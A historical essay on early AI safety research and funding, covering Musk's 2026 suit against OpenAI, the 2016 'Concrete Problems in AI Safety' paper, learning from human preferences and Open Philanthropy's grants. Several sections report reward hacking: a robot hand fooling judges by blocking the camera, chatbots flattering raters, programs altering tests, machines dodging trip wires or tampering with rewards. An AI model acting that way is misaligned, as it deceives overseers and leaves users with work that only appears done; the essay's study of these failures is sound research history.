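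On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member jury found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. OpenAI argued that the time had run out because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit dated from 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete until the 2023 investment, or at least that he did not know of it until then. The jury's finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. No court has therefore decided whether OpenAI's founders broke a charitable trust, or whether one existed.

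Musk said he would appeal. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge expected him to have a hard time and said substantial evidence supported the jury's verdict. But advisory juries are rare, and a specialist on juries told Bloomberg Law that their verdicts technically have "no standing" with an appeal court (*Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal*, 2026).

Musk also faced a procedural obstacle, because a party can normally appeal only when a court has finished with the whole case, and his still included antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims. On 19 May he asked for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. In July the judge appointed a retired judge to mediate the whole dispute. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary written after 10 August, reported that she had not granted the separate judgment and that Musk had not yet filed a notice of appeal. In late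 November Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026) still reported only that Musk had said he would appeal.

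## Concrete Problems in AI Safety, June 2016

In June 2016, six months after OpenAI was founded, six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), a list of safety problems for people who trained neural networks. They wanted problems that a machine learning researcher could start testing on existing systems. MIRI's problems suited mathematicians, and the Puerto Rico priorities ranged from corrigible machines to unemployment. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, John Schulman at OpenAI, Jacob Steinhardt at Stanford and Paul Christiano at Berkeley. By the end of August, Amodei had moved to OpenAI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum* (2016).

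When Google announced the paper, Olah wrote in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* that most earlier discussion had been "very hypothetical and speculative". He and his co-authors wrote instead about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that comes from poor design. They thought people could discuss accidents usefully without bringing in superintelligence, and that bringing it in often led to imprecise speculation. This suited their audience. In *Transcript*, an interview with Amodei and Seth Baum, Conn (2016) recalled that researchers at the four White House symposia on AI she had watched that summer repeatedly insisted that people should talk only about short-term issues.

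"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" is narrower than the Puerto Rico document. It supports work on privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy, but mostly leaves those subjects to others. It concentrates on reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and learns to maximise the total. It argues that accidents will matter more as reinforcement learning improves and programs work in more complicated surroundings with less supervision. A program that only recommends an action usually has limited power to do harm, whereas one that controls a factory may do damage before anybody can intervene.

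### Side effects

Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate the problems. If the robot is rewarded only for carrying a box across a room, it will knock over a vase of water in its path whenever that is quicker. Its designers could penalise it for breaking vases, but they would have to do the same for walls, electrical sockets and everything else in the building. The problem arises because the objective covers only one part of the world and implicitly gives no value to the rest.

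One remedy is to penalise change in general. In the simplest version, the robot's score is

score = R − λ × d(sᵢ, s₀)

where R is the reward for the task after subtracting the cost of effort, s₀ is the state of the room at the start, sᵢ is its state now, d is the distance between the two states, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose that delivering the box is worth 10 points, that the direct route loses 1 point for effort and the route around the vase loses 3, and that d is the number of objects changed. The direct route changes two objects, the box and the vase, while the longer route changes only the box.

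| Penalty for each change (λ) | Goes through the vase | Goes round the vase | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 8 | −7 | −1 | 0 |

The robot delivers the box without breaking anything only when the penalty is between 2 and 7. It breaks the vase when there is no penalty and does nothing when the penalty is 8.

Even a penalty of 4 fails if somebody else is in the room. Suppose a worker takes three files from a shelf while the robot goes round the vase. Four objects have changed, so the robot's score falls to 7 − 16 = −9. If the robot spends 2 points of effort snatching the files back and returning them to the shelf, its score rises to 7 − 2 − 4 = 1. A penalty meant to make the robot careful therefore gives it a reason to stop people from doing their work.

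A better version compares the room with how it would have been if the robot had stood still. The worker would have taken the files anyway, so the robot loses nothing by leaving her alone. But standing still isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is already holding a heavy box. The designers also need a sensible way to measure the difference between the two versions of the room. Depending on how they describe the room, a spinning fan may count as no change or as constant change.

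*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also discussed penalising a robot for putting itself in a position to do harm, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. An existing measure called "empowerment" measures how much information an agent's actions can convey to its surroundings, but a button that cuts off power to a million homes scores only one bit, because the agent can either press it or not.

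### Reward hacking and the cost of checking

A system hacks its reward when it scores well without doing the intended task. If the cleaning robot earns points for seeing no mess, it can close its eyes. If it earns points for each mess it cleans up, it can make more messes, like Russell and Norvig's vacuum cleaner. If the designers reward it for using bleach because a robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, it can pour the bleach down the drain.

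Amodei and colleagues thought these failures had general causes. A robot usually has only an imperfect view of what its designers care about. The bleach example is a case of Goodhart's law. A very capable machine might also tamper with its own reward signal, a risk already raised in the Puerto Rico priorities. If a person supplies the reward, the machine may even have a reason to coerce that person.

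One proposed remedy for reward hacking is a trip wire. The designers deliberately leave a flaw that the robot could exploit but should not, and stop the robot if it does. This doesn't prevent reward hacking, but it may reveal that a robot is inclined to do it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also mentioned the evolved circuit that became a radio, which Soares and Fallenstein had used to argue that theory should come before testing. Amodei and colleagues thought most work on reward hacking had been too theoretical, and wanted researchers to produce it in experiments.

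"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" used the term "scalable oversight" for the problem that arises when designers can recognise good work but cannot check it often enough. For example, a cleaning robot should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but keep a stray phone. Its owner could settle doubtful cases, and could judge the cleaning accurately by inspecting the office for several hours, but could not do so after each of the thousands of attempts from which the robot learns. A quicker check, such as looking for visible dirt, rewards the robot for hiding dirt under the rug.

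As a remedy, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the program sees its true reward on only a small share of attempts and has to work out what predicts it on the rest. The robot might learn that the owner's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a full inspection well, and that visible dirt is easier to check but less reliable. The paper suggested beginning with a program that balances a pole and sees its reward on a random 10% of attempts. Its section on this problem drew heavily on an informal essay by Christiano, whose work FLI's grant programme had supported.

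### Exploration and unfamiliar surroundings

A learning robot has to try things whose results it cannot predict. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Common exploration methods choose some actions at random, or assume that untried actions will turn out well, without accounting for danger. That may be harmless in a video game, but a real robot may be unable to undo its mistake.

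Engineers can rule out a few known dangers by hand, for example by programming a helicopter to climb whenever it comes too close to the ground. This becomes impractical when a system runs a power grid and could fail in ways that nobody has listed. Amodei and colleagues suggested letting a system explore freely only where even its worst action would be recoverable. A small drone can try strange manoeuvres high in the air, because a person or another program has time to rescue it. Researchers had already studied safe exploration more than perhaps any other problem on the list, but had hardly tested their methods with deep neural networks.

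The fifth problem, distributional shift, arises when a system works in an environment unlike the one it was trained in. A robot trained in factories might use harsh chemicals in an office, or try to wash the office dog with soap. Such systems may also make mistakes confidently, as some of the authors had seen when speech recognition systems trained on clear recordings were used with background noise.

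If the designers know how the new place differs, they can sometimes correct for it by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x), its frequency in the new place divided by its frequency in training. Suppose carpets make up 10% of the floors in training and 40% in the new building, and the robot makes mistakes on 30% of carpets and 2% of hard floors. Its error rate in training is about 5%. Weighting each carpet by 4 and each hard floor by 2/3 gives about 13%, a better forecast for the new building.

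The calculation assumes that the right way to clean any given floor stays the same in the new building, which the designers usually cannot test beforehand. It also fails if the new building has a kind of floor the robot has never encountered. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" therefore called for systems that could recognise when they faced situations they were not prepared for, which was also the aim of Dietterich's FLI project.

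### Near-term research for long-term goals

Amodei and colleagues described the kind of research they proposed as "likely to be robustly useful" against both short-term and long-term risks. Steinhardt had already presented much of this argument in his 2015 essay *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, which he wrote for other AI researchers while he was a doctoral student.

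Steinhardt thought AI deserved as much care as a bridge, and that machine learning did not yet meet even this ordinary standard. Its models were opaque, fragile, and hard to divide into parts that engineers could work on separately. One program that picked out names in text was 92% accurate on one collection of documents but 58% accurate on another that looked similar. Nobody had practical rules for predicting when a model trained in one situation would work in another. He expected few machine learning researchers to dispute any of this, yet little research addressed these problems.

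He then tentatively concluded that AI needed precautions beyond those of ordinary engineering, though he counted only risks that could affect a large part of the world's population, such as attacks on internet-connected vehicles or a very capable machine with too narrow a goal. A bridge has to do only a few things, mainly stay up, and engineers can describe its safety with a few properties such as tensile strength, but people would want an AI system to do many things. Its abilities might also change too quickly for engineers to learn by trial and error.

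Steinhardt thought values would be harder for a machine to learn than facts. Failed predictions may reveal a machine's false beliefs, but a machine that has learned the wrong values may never encounter anything that corrects them. He argued that this difference was fundamental and would remain even as the technology improved.

Under the heading "Long-term Goals, Near-term Research", he listed research that could begin at once, including work on how machines might learn values from unreliable evidence and how to make their decisions transparent. He thought such research would often improve existing systems too. But he kept the fragility of machine learning separate from the risk that AI might cause a global catastrophe, since an engineer could accept the first without believing in the second.

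*Concrete Problems* made it even easier to avoid the question of whether superintelligence was possible, because a researcher could work on its cleaning robot example without answering it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit *Concrete Problems* with turning the concerns of philosophers such as Bostrom into a technical agenda. They connect side effects with Bostrom's paperclip machine, and scalable oversight with the difficulty of supervising a superintelligence.

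A 2018 article from the Future of Life Institute listed interpretability and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a program) as further problems that mattered in both the near and the long term. It called for more people to study these problems in current systems while considering whether their methods would also work on more advanced ones.

The overlap could also attract people to safety research. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, later argued in the Alignment Newsletter that interesting problems would win over his colleagues better than philosophical arguments. He thought a few people motivated by extinction risk could not produce all the small improvements that safe systems would need, and that the field would not grow if they sneered at near-term work.

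### Problems that may appear only in strong systems

The main objection to studying long-term risks in weak systems is that failures with the same cause can need different remedies in weak and strong systems. A good example is the trip wire, a flaw that designers leave in a system on purpose so that they can catch it cheating. A simple robot will exploit the flaw, and its designers will catch it. Amodei and colleagues conceded that a sufficiently capable machine might recognise the flaw as a trap, avoid it, and cheat in a less obvious way. Researchers could test trip wires on weak systems for years, see them work every time, and wrongly conclude that they would work on strong ones.

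MIRI's researchers were the main defenders of this view. MIRI's director gave a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, that also started with a simple task, filling a cauldron, but moved on to a button for suspending the machine and then to what he called fundamental difficulties. The shutdown problem hardly arises with a robot that cannot understand what the button does. Cold Takes' *AI safety seems hard to measure* later made the related point that dangerous systems might appear safer than they are, making it hard to tell whether safety research was succeeding.

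The best reply to the objection that weak systems reveal little about strong ones is that nobody in 2016 had a strong system to study. Researchers could experiment on weak systems or reason mathematically about ideal ones, and both required a guess about what later machines would be like. Experiments have the advantage that they can show a method to be wrong. A safeguard that fails on a weak robot is unlikely to hold back a more intelligent machine. Success on weak systems proves much less, so researchers should be cautious about favourable results, but the experiments are still worth doing. Amodei and colleagues did not claim to have found every problem, and they wrote that the risk of larger accidents was difficult to gauge.

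### Learning from human preferences

A year later Christiano and Amodei took part in the first major experiment along these lines, a collaboration between OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) tried to train a program to do things that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or describe in a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated one-legged robot.

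The program begins by moving at random. Occasionally, a person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one, or says that they are equally good or impossible to compare. A neural network called a reward predictor learns to give each moment a score that explains these choices. The program then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to increase its predicted scores, and the person compares clips of its new behaviour. All three activities continue at the same time.

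If the predicted scores in two clips add up to A and B, the predictor's estimate that the person will prefer the first clip is

P = eᴬ / (eᴬ + eᴮ)

For totals of 2 and 1, this gives a probability of about 73%. If the person prefers the second clip, training adjusts the predictor to narrow the gap or reverse it. In much the same way, the difference between two chess players' ratings gives the chance that one will beat the other. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the 73% to about 71%. They trained three predictors and usually asked people about the clips on which these disagreed most, although on some tasks this worked worse than choosing clips at random.

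In the tests on standard tasks, the researchers hid the true score from the program and used it only to measure results. Paid contractors made most of the comparisons after reading a description of one or two sentences.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 for each task | Close to training with the true score on all eight |
| Seven Atari games | 5,500 for each game | Substantial learning on most games, but often below training with the true score |
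| Repeated backflips | 900 | Learned, with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Learned |
| Driving level with other cars in a game | About 1,300 | Learned for much of the game, but changes of background confused it |

Training on human judgement sometimes worked better than training on the game's score. In the racing game Enduro, a program that explores at random rarely overtakes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. People gave the program credit for getting closer to overtaking, and it learned to play better than a program trained on the score with one standard method. But in Qbert, the program trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

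The method took little human time or money. Contractors needed three to five seconds on average to make a comparison, and the backflip took less than an hour of human time, during which the program gained about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). One of the researchers had spent two hours writing a formula for a backflip by hand, and the result was less elegant. For an Atari game, Christiano and colleagues estimated that computing cost about $25 and that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the American minimum wage. People judged less than 1% of the program's behaviour, a figure that Christiano and colleagues gave as about 0.1% in the NIPS conference version.

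This was good evidence that a small amount of oversight could achieve a lot, but only on tasks that people could judge at a glance. The researchers themselves made the comparisons for the backflip and the other new behaviours. They ran each test with human judges only once, so luck may have affected individual results. Amodei told The Register that the results were limited to very simple environments.

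The experiment also produced reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the beginning, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Asking people for new comparisons throughout training prevented this. In another test, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the human judges approved. OpenAI added thick white lines to the picture to help the judges see depth. This solved the problem for that robot but did not address other ways of deceiving a judge.

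### From backflips to chatbots

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to a question either, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. OpenAI applied the method to language models, and in 2022 used it to train ChatGPT. People compared written answers instead of clips, a reward predictor learned from their choices, and OpenAI trained the language model to produce answers that the predictor scored highly. Other companies did much the same, and reinforcement learning from human feedback became a standard part of training language models. The research helped existing systems, as Steinhardt had predicted, but it also made them much easier to sell, so companies' use of it is only weak evidence that it reduced long-term risk.

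Safety researchers continued to treat the underlying problems as open. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed learning a reward function from people as a research direction for alignment in general. Schulman and Steinhardt joined Hendrycks and Carlini in writing another list of problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), prompted partly by the new large models. They called for research on withstanding hazards, identifying them, steering machine-learning systems, and reducing the risks of deploying them.

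Reward hacking remains unsolved in 2026. A reward predictor only estimates what people want, and the people who train it can be wrong. A chatbot can earn a higher score by flattering the person who rates it, and a program that writes software can pass a test by altering the test.

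## Open Philanthropy becomes the main funder, 2015 to 2017

By 2017 the Open Philanthropy Project, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, had become the largest funder of AI safety. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, four of whom also advised it. The project's money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. They gave it through their foundation, Good Ventures. The project deliberately let a few people decide most of its strategy. The most important was its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, who had founded GiveWell with Elie Hassenfeld in 2007. He had thought for years that MIRI's arguments were probably wrong.

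### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalled first hearing MIRI's arguments in 2007. He enjoyed discussing them and accepted that a very powerful machine might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed MIRI, and he assumed that the experts had strong objections they weren't bothering to write down. He also thought MIRI's plans were unrealistic, since its staff seemed to believe that they might build general AI themselves, well ahead of everybody else.

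By 2012 he suspected that the experts objected to MIRI's assumption that advanced AI would be an agent, which acts on the world to achieve a goal. It might instead be only a tool, like a route planner that works out the best way to the airport and leaves the driving to you. He made this argument in a long public critique of MIRI that year.

The critique also responded to donors who said that MIRI's goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success made it the best charity. This reasoning is called Pascal's Mugging, after a thought experiment in which an unarmed mugger promises an enormous reward in return for your wallet. If the reward is large enough, its expected value seems to justify handing over the wallet, however unlikely the mugger is to deliver. Karnofsky rejected this reasoning, as did MIRI, which had coined the term.

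In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on machine learning. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid of looking unserious, but didn't necessarily have specific reasons for dismissing it. Early in 2014 his staff began a brief investigation, described in Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and interviewed Russell, Dietterich and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon University.

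The response to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* then tested Karnofsky's theory about the experts. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, but clearer. He would have predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was a problem, the published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and none of the AI researchers he read argued that AI would be a tool. Advances in reinforcement learning had already made that argument less convincing, because the method trains a program to act. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference persuaded him that the experts had no strong hidden objections. He considered the open letter too broad to count as an endorsement of Bostrom.

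He concluded that the subject had no experts in the usual sense. No branch of computer science dealt with it, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought about it more than Bostrom and MIRI's staff.

Karnofsky was right that silence from people who have not considered a question is poor evidence about the answer. But his discovery only removed a reason to dismiss the risk and did not show that the risk was large. The discussion of the open letter in the 2014–15 investigation blurred this distinction. The argument was that if the signatories meant to support research on losing control of AI, their support was a reason to take the problem seriously, and if they didn't, they had signed without thinking about the question, which was also a reason to worry. But a signatory could have thought about the question, judged the danger remote, and signed because the letter was mild.

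Karnofsky considered whether his social life had influenced him. He shared a house with Beckstead, formerly of FHI, but thought this mattered relatively little. Such influence is hard to judge in oneself, and several of the people he relied on for advice about AI were close friends.

By early 2015 he had begun to worry that whatever had convinced him had convinced other donors too, so the cause no longer needed his money. Over the following year, he helped fund FLI's grant competition and paid Dewey to survey the field. He also came to think that advanced AI might arrive much sooner than he had expected.

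### Ten per cent within twenty years

In Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the forecast comes first and the case for spending money follows in a second post. Comparing transformative AI with the agricultural and industrial revolutions left a lot of room for judgement, so he listed three developments that would probably qualify:

- AI that could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that transforms the world
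- AI that could do, at roughly human cost, the work that made up most of the world's full-time jobs or wages in 2016
- a technology that is itself a form of AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, and has an equally large effect

A machine can meet this definition without matching people at everything. For example, one that only read scientific papers, proposed hypotheses and designed experiments might speed up science enough to meet it.

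In 2016, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He was fairly confident of that figure, and highly confident that a thorough investigation would give at least 1%. In the best available survey, AI researchers estimated when there would be a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Their median answer was 2024 and their mean was 2034. These answers were consistent with his estimate, but he gave the survey little weight because he thought respondents had answered off the top of their heads and might be unusually enthusiastic about AI.

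Karnofsky relied more on three friends, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. With three other young researchers, they listed "core open problems", the kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines couldn't. Karnofsky said he would have lowered his estimate if the list had been longer and more varied. But it was not clearly long, many of the problems seemed likely to have overlapping solutions, and none clearly needed decades of trial and error. Deep learning had already shown that one general method could bring large improvements. In a leading image-recognition contest, the best program's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, below a trained person's 5.1%. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs of similar breadth might be enough. The group's combined estimate was 10% or more.

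He also explained that this was not Pascal's Mugging, because he had reached 10% through an investigation that could have given a different answer, not by picking a number he couldn't rule out. For comparison, he gave no more than a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years.

This is a reasonable defence of the method, but outsiders could not check the result. The list of problems was unpublished, the conversations were private, and six early-career researchers excited about deep learning were not a representative sample of the field. Karnofsky admitted nearly all of this and said he didn't expect the post to convince anyone who had not taken part.

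### The case for spending money

In the second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky applied the three tests effective altruists use: importance, neglectedness and tractability. He expected AI to do much more good than harm, and he thought the systems of 2016 did not pose the worst risks.

He considered the cause important because of two kinds of danger. The first, misuse risk, was that AI would speed up the invention of some enormously powerful technology and that a dictator or terrorist group would get hold of it. He called the potential damage "nearly limitless". In the earlier investigation, Amodei had suggested that nuclear deterrence might become unstable if one country expected another to have AI run its military strategy, a case that the safety groups had hardly studied.

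Accident risk was the danger of a system pursuing the wrong goal. Karnofsky's example was a program that tampers with its own reward signal, a problem also predicted in the Puerto Rico priorities. The program could do this only once it was sophisticated and had a lot of data about the world, so it could pass every test before then. He thought such a global catastrophe fairly unlikely because people would take precautions, though institutions racing one another might take too few. He gave lower priority to unemployment and inequality, which he expected to develop gradually and to attract other funders.

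The cause also looked neglected. Only a few organisations worked on it, most of them connected with effective altruism, and their staff had few ties to mainstream machine learning. Universities gave researchers little reason to work on it. Musk, the only other large private donor Karnofsky knew of, had turned his attention to OpenAI.

Tractability had always been his biggest doubt. Because transformative AI might be more than 100 years away, he used to think that early technical work would be irrelevant by the time it arrived. He became less doubtful for two reasons. Early preparation would matter most if transformative AI came within 20 years, and AI that arrived that soon would probably resemble existing systems more closely. He had also found technical problems that seemed worth studying whatever the date, and in June he added a link to "Concrete Problems" as a guide to them.

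Karnofsky also argued that even if the research proved useless, paying for it would increase the number of technically trained people who had thought about the risks, and they might be needed later. He compared this with the slow support that foundations had given to other young fields. But this argument would justify almost any spending on researchers. Karnofsky partly recognised this, and said that the field would grow best if the work was good and plausibly useful in itself.

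### What a 10% chance is worth

A donor who compares causes by expected value multiplies the size of each possible benefit by its probability. In the illustration here, Karnofsky supplied the 10% and the 1%, and the other numbers are invented. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a billion people, and the money for AI safety grants could instead pay for a health programme certain to save 10,000 lives. The expected number of lives saved by the grants is a billion multiplied by the three percentages in each row.

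| Chance of transformative AI within 20 years | Chance that it then causes the catastrophe | Share of that danger the grants remove | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 1% | 50,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 0.5% | 1% | 5,000 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.01% | 500 |
| 10% | 5% | −1% | −50,000 |

In the first row, the AI grants save five times as many lives as the health programme, although there is a 90% chance that no transformative AI arrives in time for them to matter. In the next three rows, the health programme saves more lives. In the last row, the grants increase the danger, for instance by speeding up a race.

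All three percentages affect the answer equally, but Karnofsky had investigated only the first in much depth. He reported very large differences of opinion about the second. The argument is weakest at the third, which nobody had measured and which could easily be wrong by a factor of 100 or have the wrong sign. If a donor also counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent, as Bostrom does, the stakes become so large that almost any chance of helping is enough. This can make the uncertainty seem unimportant, but it brings the argument close to the one Karnofsky had rejected in 2012.

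### His reservations, and 25 conversations

Karnofsky listed several ways Open Philanthropy might waste money or do harm. AI companies might do all the necessary work themselves. He and his friends might be an "echo chamber". Clumsy support for unpopular research might make leading AI researchers take the subject less seriously.

He was particularly worried about premature regulation. He thought that regulating AI in 2016 would probably slow down useful systems or drive research underground or abroad. People he paid to study misuse would have an incentive to draw attention to it, which might bring regulation sooner. But exaggerated press coverage had already made early regulation a real possibility, so he was willing to fund careful policy analysis, even if the analysts only argued against regulation for the foreseeable future.

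To test its plans, Open Philanthropy asked to talk with 35 AI researchers it did not already know well, making a particular effort to find sceptics. By May, 25 had agreed, about three-quarters of them tenure-track academics or senior researchers at companies. Karnofsky said he found fewer strong sceptics than he had expected and that the conversations made him slightly more positive about the cause.

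The slight weight he gave these conversations was about right. Most of the researchers had not spent much time on the question, so their general support meant little. A few prominent people who he thought might be highly sceptical declined to talk, and they were the most likely to have challenged him strongly. The conversations were also confidential, so readers could not see what the couple of strong sceptics he did meet had said.

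### The grants of 2016 and 2017

Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that the main investment that year would be senior staff time, and that it might be a long time before he recommended large sums. Open Philanthropy awarded $5.6 million to a Berkeley centre in August 2016 and $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017.

Open Philanthropy's staff chose these grants without an open competition. They looked for promising people, talked to them over months, and consulted the technical advisers, because they believed AI researchers could best judge which problems were tractable and which colleagues were good. This approach suited a small field in which few people were ready to apply for money. It also gave the advisers a great deal of influence.

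The totals below come from a list of grants that riceissa (2017), an independent compiler, posted online in August 2017. MIRI's October grant has been added, and FHI's has been corrected to the amount given in Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017). Each grant is counted in full in the year Open Philanthropy made it.

| Year | AI safety awards | Largest award | Its share of the total |
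|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1,186,000 | Future of Life Institute, $1,186,000 | 100% |
| 2016 | $6,551,075 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, $5,555,550 | 85% |
| 2017 | At least $39.7 million | OpenAI, $30,000,000 | At most 76% |

The 2017 figure is a minimum because the list stops in August. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* estimates that the entire field spent $6.56 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy granted almost the same amount that year, but it did not pay for the entire field. Most of its total was a grant to be spent over five years, and counting only a fifth of that grant would reduce the total to about $2.1 million.

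The smaller awards of 2016 included $500,000 to MIRI, $264,525 to George Mason University and $199,000 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for civil liberties online. In 2017 FHI received $1,995,425, the UCLA School of Law $1,536,222 and the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms $2.4 million. Yoshua Bengio, who headed the Montreal institute, had complained two years earlier that talk of extreme danger from AI confused the public, so Open Philanthropy was clearly funding people outside its own circle.

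### The Center for Human-Compatible AI

Stuart Russell launched the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016. Open Philanthropy gave it a grant of $5,555,550 over five years (*UC Berkeley Center for Human-Compatible AI 2016*). Russell's partners included the computer scientists Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan and the psychologist Tom Griffiths at Berkeley, Bart Selman and Joseph Halpern at Cornell, and two professors at Michigan.

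The centre's main idea was that a machine should learn what people want instead of following a fixed objective written by its programmers. *New Center for Human-Compatible AI* (Conn, 2016) called this value alignment. Russell's group had already begun this work under its FLI grant, with the two-player game in which only the person knows the goal. The centre planned to extend this work in several directions.

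Machines might learn values from text and video as well as from watching people act. They would have to handle goals involving concepts such as health and death, which nobody can define completely and a machine can't observe directly. They would also need to allow for human inconsistency. A program that takes every action as a sign of what a person values would wrongly conclude that someone who lights a cigarette while meaning to quit wants to smoke for the rest of their life. Another problem was how a machine should act when it serves several people who want different things, or one person whose values change.

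Open Philanthropy had several reasons to fund Russell's centre. Its research on the history of philanthropy suggested that donors who successfully built new fields had very often founded academic centres. It thought a well-funded centre at a leading university would give students curious about AI safety somewhere to go and make the subject part of mainstream AI. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority.

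Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant averaged $1.1 million a year, so he needed other funders. He had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation, but had already committed most of it or soon would. He had also applied to the NSF for $7–10 million. Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the NSF's decision, because guaranteed long-term money would help him recruit.

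Unusually for a funder, Open Philanthropy published a forecast that it could later check. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the advisers. By giving a major grant only even odds of reaching this modest target, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the grant was speculative. It was evidently satisfied with the outcome, because in January 2021 it gave the centre a further $11,955,246 over five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*.

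### Thirty million dollars and a seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI first asked Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with a larger proposal. It would give OpenAI $10 million a year for three years to spend on anything, and Karnofsky would join the board and oversee safety and governance with one other member.

Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017) states that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to a company that was trying to build transformative AI, did leading research and employed leading researchers. Only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly met these criteria. If transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI might have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. The partnership would also let Open Philanthropy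 respond to unpredictable events, and might make safety a respectable career for AI researchers. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research, the study of future policy problems and good basic research.

Open Philanthropy had disagreed with OpenAI's original emphasis on distributing AI widely, but by 2017 it knew of no clear disagreement between them. Open Philanthropy also said that its grant would not make OpenAI too dependent on one donor, because OpenAI had other sources of income.

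The page ends by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties mattered more than the friendships around FLI's competition, because an outside panel ranked FLI's proposals. Open Philanthropy consulted safety groups and other AI laboratories about OpenAI, but its account mentions no independent panel. Open Philanthropy also wrote that its choice of OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading candidates rested largely on the views of its technical advisers, two of whom were on OpenAI's staff. These two advisers' opinion of OpenAI was probably well informed, and many outsiders would have agreed with it, but they could not be neutral, even with their ties disclosed.

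The size of the grant drew criticism within weeks. Hoffman (2017), a blogger unconnected with the LinkedIn founder who backed OpenAI, pointed out in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that it exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. On riceissa's list, it was about three times the total awarded until then. Hoffman suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI. If so, he argued, OpenAI's real gain was the endorsement of a respected safety funder, and Open Philanthropy gained standing in return.

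In April 2017 that was a sensible inference from the $1 billion in pledges. But most of the pledged money never arrived, and Open Philanthropy supplied more than a fifth of the donations that did, so the grant was a significant source of money for OpenAI. That answers Hoffman's suspicion but strengthens another objection, because unrestricted money helped OpenAI compete. Open Philanthropy itself wrote that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing the state of the art, and Karnofsky had warned a year earlier that institutions racing each other might neglect safety.

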